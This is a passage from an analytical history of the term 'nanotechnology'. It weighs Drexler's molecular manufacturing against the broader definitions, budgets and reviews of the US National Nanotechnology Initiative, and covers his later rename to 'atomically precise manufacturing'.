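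Jones also argues that a history that starts with Feynman understates Drexler's originality, because the 1981 paper and *Engines of Creation* take the machinery of living cells as their model, a subject Feynman barely touched. But he thinks Drexler drew the wrong lesson when he moved from ribosomes to scaled-down gears, because physics works very differently for a molecular machine in water than for a machine in a workshop.

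Drexler had told Smalley that Feynman's vision was "fundamentally mechanical, not biological" and that molecular manufacturing followed it. But in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an essay for Times Higher Education, he came close to Jones's view of the early work, writing that he should have started describing desktop factories sooner, "rather than a biologically inspired process". Keiper conceded that stressing Feynman could be unfair to Drexler, but said he would still quibble about the NNI.

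Finally, Jones estimated that the United States did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology, and he wrote that the American quarrel "just isn't relevant" in China, Korea and Japan. McCray gives an early example from Japan, where the trade ministry pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991 with the country's electronics industry in mind. Chip research therefore had a claim to the word, and to public money under that name, nine years before the NNI.

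McCray's history also supports Jones on the American programme. Its chief organiser was Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer who joined the National Science Foundation in 1990 and soon helped to start a small programme on making nano-sized particles. From there he developed a plan for a national initiative costing about $500 million a year, which he presented at the White House in March 1999. McCray describes him as determined to rid the field of its exaggerated claims. The NNI thus grew partly out of particle research, and particle researchers did not have to take it over from anyone.

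Drexler's supporters have better evidence about how politicians understood nanotechnology. He testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1992, where Al Gore received his ideas enthusiastically. In April 1998 Neal Lane, soon to be Clinton's science adviser, told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, a promise McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. During the debate on the 2003 Act, Representative Michael Burgess spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", according to The New Atlantis. Roco never designed the programme to build Drexler's factory, but the programme's advocates used some of Drexler's promises to win support.

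### The new name as rehabilitation

McCray's 2013 essay on the new name, written after only a first skim of *Radical Abundance*, compares Drexler to Communist Party members who fell from favour, vanished and later returned to public life. McCray offers some evidence of the fall, noting that Richard Jones described Drexler in 2006 as "the name that can't be spoken in polite society". That reputation gave Drexler a reason to want a new term, regardless of whether he thought the old one was imprecise.

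McCray also reports Drexler's view that "nanotechnology" had become too politicised, and adds in brackets that Drexler's own writings had a lot to do with that. The record supports McCray. *Engines of Creation* warned that replicating assemblers threatened life on Earth, and in 2003 Drexler told Smalley that failing to develop molecular manufacturing "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament". Claims that a technology endangers the planet and is a matter of military survival are likely to make politicians and lobbyists take an interest in its name.

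Drexler has partial answers to both charges. He wrote in the open letter to Smalley that he had relabelled his long-term goal "molecular manufacturing" to "minimize confusion". That letter came ten years before the book that McCray treats as central to Drexler's return. In the Times Higher Education essay, Drexler also accepted some responsibility for the public image. He wrote that an earlier emphasis on factories would have tended to replace the swarms of "nanobugs" with a bulky machine on small rubber feet.

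McCray doubts that the new term marks a new idea. He writes that APM, at its core, goes back to the earlier programme of building things atom by atom. Drexler's allies also see continuity, but they approve of it. The Foresight Institute's *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology* treats APM as another name for the same idea, and credits *Radical Abundance* with making people readier to accept that it is feasible. The change of name could not answer a challenge from Smalley, who died in 2005. He had asked Drexler to describe a selective chemistry that worked without water.

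## What the records show about the program and the new name

### Three definitions in 1990

In the summer of 1990 the *Whole Earth Review*, a Californian magazine, printed a debate on whether Drexler's machines could work. *Critique of Nanotechnology*, the opening attack by a science journalist (Garfinkel, 1990), began with the point that the word meant "very different things to different people". To Howard Craighead, director of the National Nanofabrication Facility at Cornell University, it meant using chip-making techniques to produce smaller and smaller devices. To Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, it meant synthetic organic chemistry, in which chemists build complicated molecules to a plan. To Drexler it meant self-replicating microscopic robots that could manipulate matter atom by atom.

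Drexler replied in the same issue. He pointed out that chip-making and organic chemistry already had names, while his proposal had no name but "nanotechnology". He believed he had brought the word into general use, and he wanted people to keep its "original meaning", arguing that an important technology needs a brief, unambiguous name. In 2013 he used much the same argument to justify dropping the word.

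Some of the chemists' remarks support Drexler's account of why other researchers later wanted the word. Danheiser said the enthusiasts were "putting a lot of glamor into chemistry", which was one reason he hesitated to "puncture their balloon". He thought chemists who made molecules with complex functions were doing rudimentary nanotechnology, though he doubted they would call it that. James Nowick, who was finishing a doctorate in the same field, wanted chemists to find spokespeople to tell the public that chemistry was exciting and that Congress should pay for more of it. These chemists saw in 1990 that the word had a glamour their own subject lacked. The chip-makers are a different case, since Craighead's laboratory already had "nano" in its name.

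### Counting "nano"

Researchers adopted the prefix quickly after that. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted scientific papers with "nano" in the title: 378 in 1990, 1,677 in 1991 and 23,015 in 2003. National Science Foundation grants with "nano" in the title rose from the low tens around 1990 to almost 600 in 2003.

The two policy scholars thought some of this was "almost certainly" opportunism, as scientists relabelled existing work to suit the latest funding fashion. They also credited new instruments that made new kinds of research possible. Their counts cannot separate the two causes, and a search for the prefix could also pick up words such as "nanosecond". But the jump in 1991 looks more like relabelling than new research. The National Science Foundation started its first programme devoted to the nanoscale that year with about $6 million, which could hardly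 have produced 1,300 extra papers within months. A change in how the database indexed papers might also explain the jump.

The press was much slower to use the word. Newspapers and magazines in the Lexis-Nexis database used "nanotechnology" only tens of times a year in the early 1990s, 183 times in 1999, 423 times in 2000 and more than 1,750 times in 2003. Thousands of research papers therefore had "nano" in their titles before the general public had heard much about nanotechnology. If researchers chose the label to impress anyone, it was more likely the people awarding grants than newspaper readers.

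### Which definition came first

The NNI's plan of February 2000 could easily give the impression that the government launched the programme on Drexler's meaning of nanotechnology. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) defined nanotechnology, in essence, as building large structures by working on molecules "atom by atom". The officials who designed the programme promised products built up from atoms and molecules, with less material and less pollution. Drexler had been making similar promises since 1986.

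The next sentence of the definition, however, concerns structures of about 1 to 100 nanometres and the unusual behaviour of matter at that size. The examples are also broad, including the reading heads of computer disk drives, catalysts with nanometre-sized pores, and clay particles that could replace the carbon black in tyres. The officials wrote that building from the bottom up should ideally use self-organisation and self-assembly, whereas Drexler wanted machines to put the molecules in place.

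The same working group had already published the broad definition five months earlier. The National Science and Technology Council's *Nanotechnology Research Directions* (1999), which grew out of a workshop held that January, calls nanotechnology "the popular term" for making and using functional structures with at least one dimension measured in nanometres. One chapter covers dispersions and coatings, and another covers electronic devices and sensors. *Nanostructure Science and Technology* (Siegel, Hu and Roco), a companion survey of research around the world, has a similar range, from particles and coatings to porous materials and devices.

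The 1999 workshop report also contains an earlier version of the sentence about the essence of nanotechnology. It is nearly identical, but lacks the words "atom by atom" and has "larger structures" where the 2000 plan has "large structures". The officials therefore started with a broad definition and added the phrase that sounds like Drexler when they wrote the plan that went to Congress. They had also used it in publicity. Bennett and Sarewitz describe a 1999 brochure, *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, that presented the goal to the public as "unprecedented control over the material world".

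Drexler had little basis for calling the phrase a distortion of his views, since he admitted in the 1990 debate that he had "sometimes used language that may suggest literal atom-by-atom construction". He said the assemblers would in general probably carry out reactions that each added one or several atoms, rather than build literally atom by atom.

These dates rule out Warwick's account, in which Bill Joy's warning led the programme's managers to redefine the field without mentioning atoms or molecules. Joy's essay appeared in April 2000, seven months after the workshop report. Atoms and molecules also stayed in the definition. The White House budget office's wording for the 2001 budget, reproduced in the Bioengineering Consortium's *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, begins with research "at the atomic, molecular, or macromolecular levels". In 2006 the NNI still listed atomic-scale control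 as one of three parts of its definition.

Fear may still explain the tone of the attacks on Drexler's ideas after 2000, by which time the definition of nanotechnology was already broad. Bennett and Sarewitz suspected that technical objections alone could not account for how energetically scientists attacked Joy and Drexler. They speculated that if runaway nanobots were possible, Joy would have a strong case for giving up some lines of research, which scientists found unthinkable.

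### The officials' own account

*The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Lane and Kalil, 2005), written by two of the programme's main advocates in the White House, describes how they won support for it and traces the concept to Feynman's 1959 lecture. Officials from several agencies began sharing information in 1996, and work on a formal initiative started in the autumn of 1998. The advocates told the agencies that if they asked for more nanoscale money than the budget office had advised, the White House group would fight for it. They also chose goals that were easy to explain to the public, such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube.

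Lane and Kalil wanted to revive federal funding for the physical sciences and engineering, which had fallen behind biomedical research. They expected nanotechnology to help because it built on condensed-matter physics, materials science and chemistry. Money for chemists and materials scientists was therefore part of the programme's purpose from the start, which is directly relevant to the charge that other fields captured it. Lane and Kalil mention self-replicating assemblers only as one of Joy's scenarios, with which they say most scientists disagree.

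They say they set out to fund a broad field, and the documents from 1999 support that main claim. But as interested parties, they had reason to prefer a history that began with a Nobel laureate.

Their article also partly supports Drexler's complaint that important work was getting lost. In 2005, five years into the programme, they wrote that biology offered engineers a model for assembling molecules into large, complex structures, but that biologists tended to study existing systems instead of creating new ones. They wanted at least one federal science agency to have the money and mandate to build a research community for uses outside medicine. Two of the NNI's founders thus considered an approach close to the one Drexler proposed in 1981 to be neglected.

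### Where the money went

The early budgets contain direct evidence of relabelling. In the 2000 plan, officials put federal spending on nanotechnology at $116 million for 1997 and $270 million for 2000, but they used a broader definition for 2000. The 1997 figure covers only work to make and use nanostructures and devices, while the 2000 figure also includes research that only observes and describes what happens at that scale. Part of the increase therefore came from the broader definition, though the plan does not include enough information to calculate how much.

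Between 2001 and 2002 the NNI's budget grew by about $140 million, to $605 million. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) cites an estimate by some of the programme's coordinators that 25 to 30 per cent of the increase was existing research that agencies had reclassified or reallocated. That is $35 million to $42 million, or 6 to 7 per cent of the 2002 budget.

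*A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council review that Congress ordered in the 2003 Act, gives budget figures for what the agencies planned to fund in 2006.

| Category | Planned spending, 2006 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Devices and systems | 244 | 23% |
| Basic phenomena and processes | 234 | 22% |
| Nanomaterials | 228 | 22% |
| Major facilities and instruments | 148 | 14% |
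| Effects on society, including safety and education | 82 | 8% |
| Measurement and standards | 71 | 7% |
| Nanomanufacturing | 47 | 4% |
| Total | 1,054 | 100% |

Materials and devices together took 45 per cent of the program's budget, but Drexler's complaint that nanomaterials research hijacked the term applies to only about a fifth of the budget. He could fairly add that the devices weren't what he meant by nanotechnology either.

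Spending has since grown a good deal. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2025 Budget* puts the total since 2001 at more than $45 billion, including a record request of $2.2 billion for 2025. The *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* lists a request of $1.45 billion, about a third less.

### What the 2006 reviewers made of molecular manufacturing

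Congress had asked the National Research Council whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. The reviewers could easily say yes, because manufacturers already used it to make certain membranes and simple medical sensors. But they cautioned that simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a faulty product rises with the number of parts.

Suppose one join in a million goes wrong. Then 99.9 per cent of products with 1,000 joins would be perfect, but only 37 per cent of those with a million joins would be, and about one in 22,000 of those with ten million. Makers of complex products therefore need some way to restrict how parts move, remove defective ones or correct mistakes. This led the reviewers to the broader question of whether a manufacturing system could build complex products with molecular precision, and so to Drexler's proposal.

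They wrote that his factory would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. They acknowledged that *Nanosystems* offers technical arguments that machines could meet these requirements, and Open Philanthropy later noted that they identified no specific flaw in the book's calculations. Their concern was the lack of experiments, because they thought a computer model can show that a structure would be stable but not how to build it.

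The National Research Council concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The range of reactions was what Smalley and Drexler had argued about in 2003, and the council endorsed neither Smalley's "impossible" nor Drexler's figures. George Whitesides, the Harvard chemist who had been sceptical of Drexler's ideas in the 1990s, was one of twelve outside experts who commented on the draft.

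The reviewers compared Drexler's work with Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel, the precedent Drexler likes to cite, and with studies of space elevators, which depend on materials that engineers cannot yet make. Visionary engineering of this kind may or may not lead to working technology.

Some of the reviewers' evidence for atomic precision came from chip-making, which Drexler had excluded from nanotechnology in 1986. Researchers could already remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, the technique on which Von Ehr based his version of APM, and an Australian group had used it to place single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal. The reviewers saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning at this scale. They calculated that if the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, around 2046.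 They warned that the silicon transistor would stop working before then, so manufacturers might have no commercial reason to keep shrinking features. Patterning a chip surface also falls far short of building large objects in a factory.

### Whether anyone paid for the experiments

The reviewers recommended funding "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". They suggested looking for useful directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, choosing a few basic experiments critical to the long-term goal, and starting with tests of principle valuable in themselves.

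Nine years later, Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort towards APM, although the NNI's budget for 2015 exceeded $1.5 billion. Some relevant research was under way for other, shorter-term purposes, so scientists may well have done the recommended kinds of experiments without a programme to connect them.

Drexler blamed the slow progress on a lack of agreement about whether APM was feasible and how to reach it. Richard Jones thought the science was hard, though he accepted that ambitious and uncertain projects had trouble getting funded. He estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is $15 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the NNI's 2015 budget. No dedicated programme existed at the time, so nobody can tell from the record whether the money would have produced results.

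### What the new name separated

The new name helped Open Philanthropy in one respect. Its staff were looking for technologies that might cause a global catastrophe. They knew of arguments that APM or the 1986 assemblers could cause one, but of no such arguments about other nanotechnology. With a separate term, they could set aside carbon nanotubes and scanning microscopes in a paragraph and move on to the risks. They worried mainly that factories able to make more factories would let states or small groups produce new weapons quickly and cheaply, and that countries might race to develop APM first.

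The new name was less successful at separating the factory from the assemblers. Britain's Royal Society had dismissed "molecular manufacturing" in a report, having seen no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the criticism was aimed at the older idea and could not tell whether it also applied to APM. Of five experts whose forecasts they compared, Drexler and Chris Phoenix thought that a transformative form of APM might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, while the other three expected it later. Drexler had complained in 2013 that "nanotechnology" was too flexible, but Open Philanthropy found that APM was also "a multifaceted concept that lacks a precise definition", and so was unsure how far the five disagreed.

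Open Philanthropy's staff took their definition of APM from a conversation with Drexler, so their success in telling it apart from nanomaterials is weak evidence of how a stranger would understand the phrase. Even they began their study by explaining how nanotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and APM differ.

Official usage of "nanotechnology" has not changed. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) describes it as the science and technology of things between 1 and 100 nanometres. *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) lists the initiative's spending categories for 2026 as foundational research, applications and devices, infrastructure, education, and responsible development. Any work towards APM would have to be counted under one of these categories, so readers of the federal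 budget still cannot tell how much, if anything, the government spends on it.
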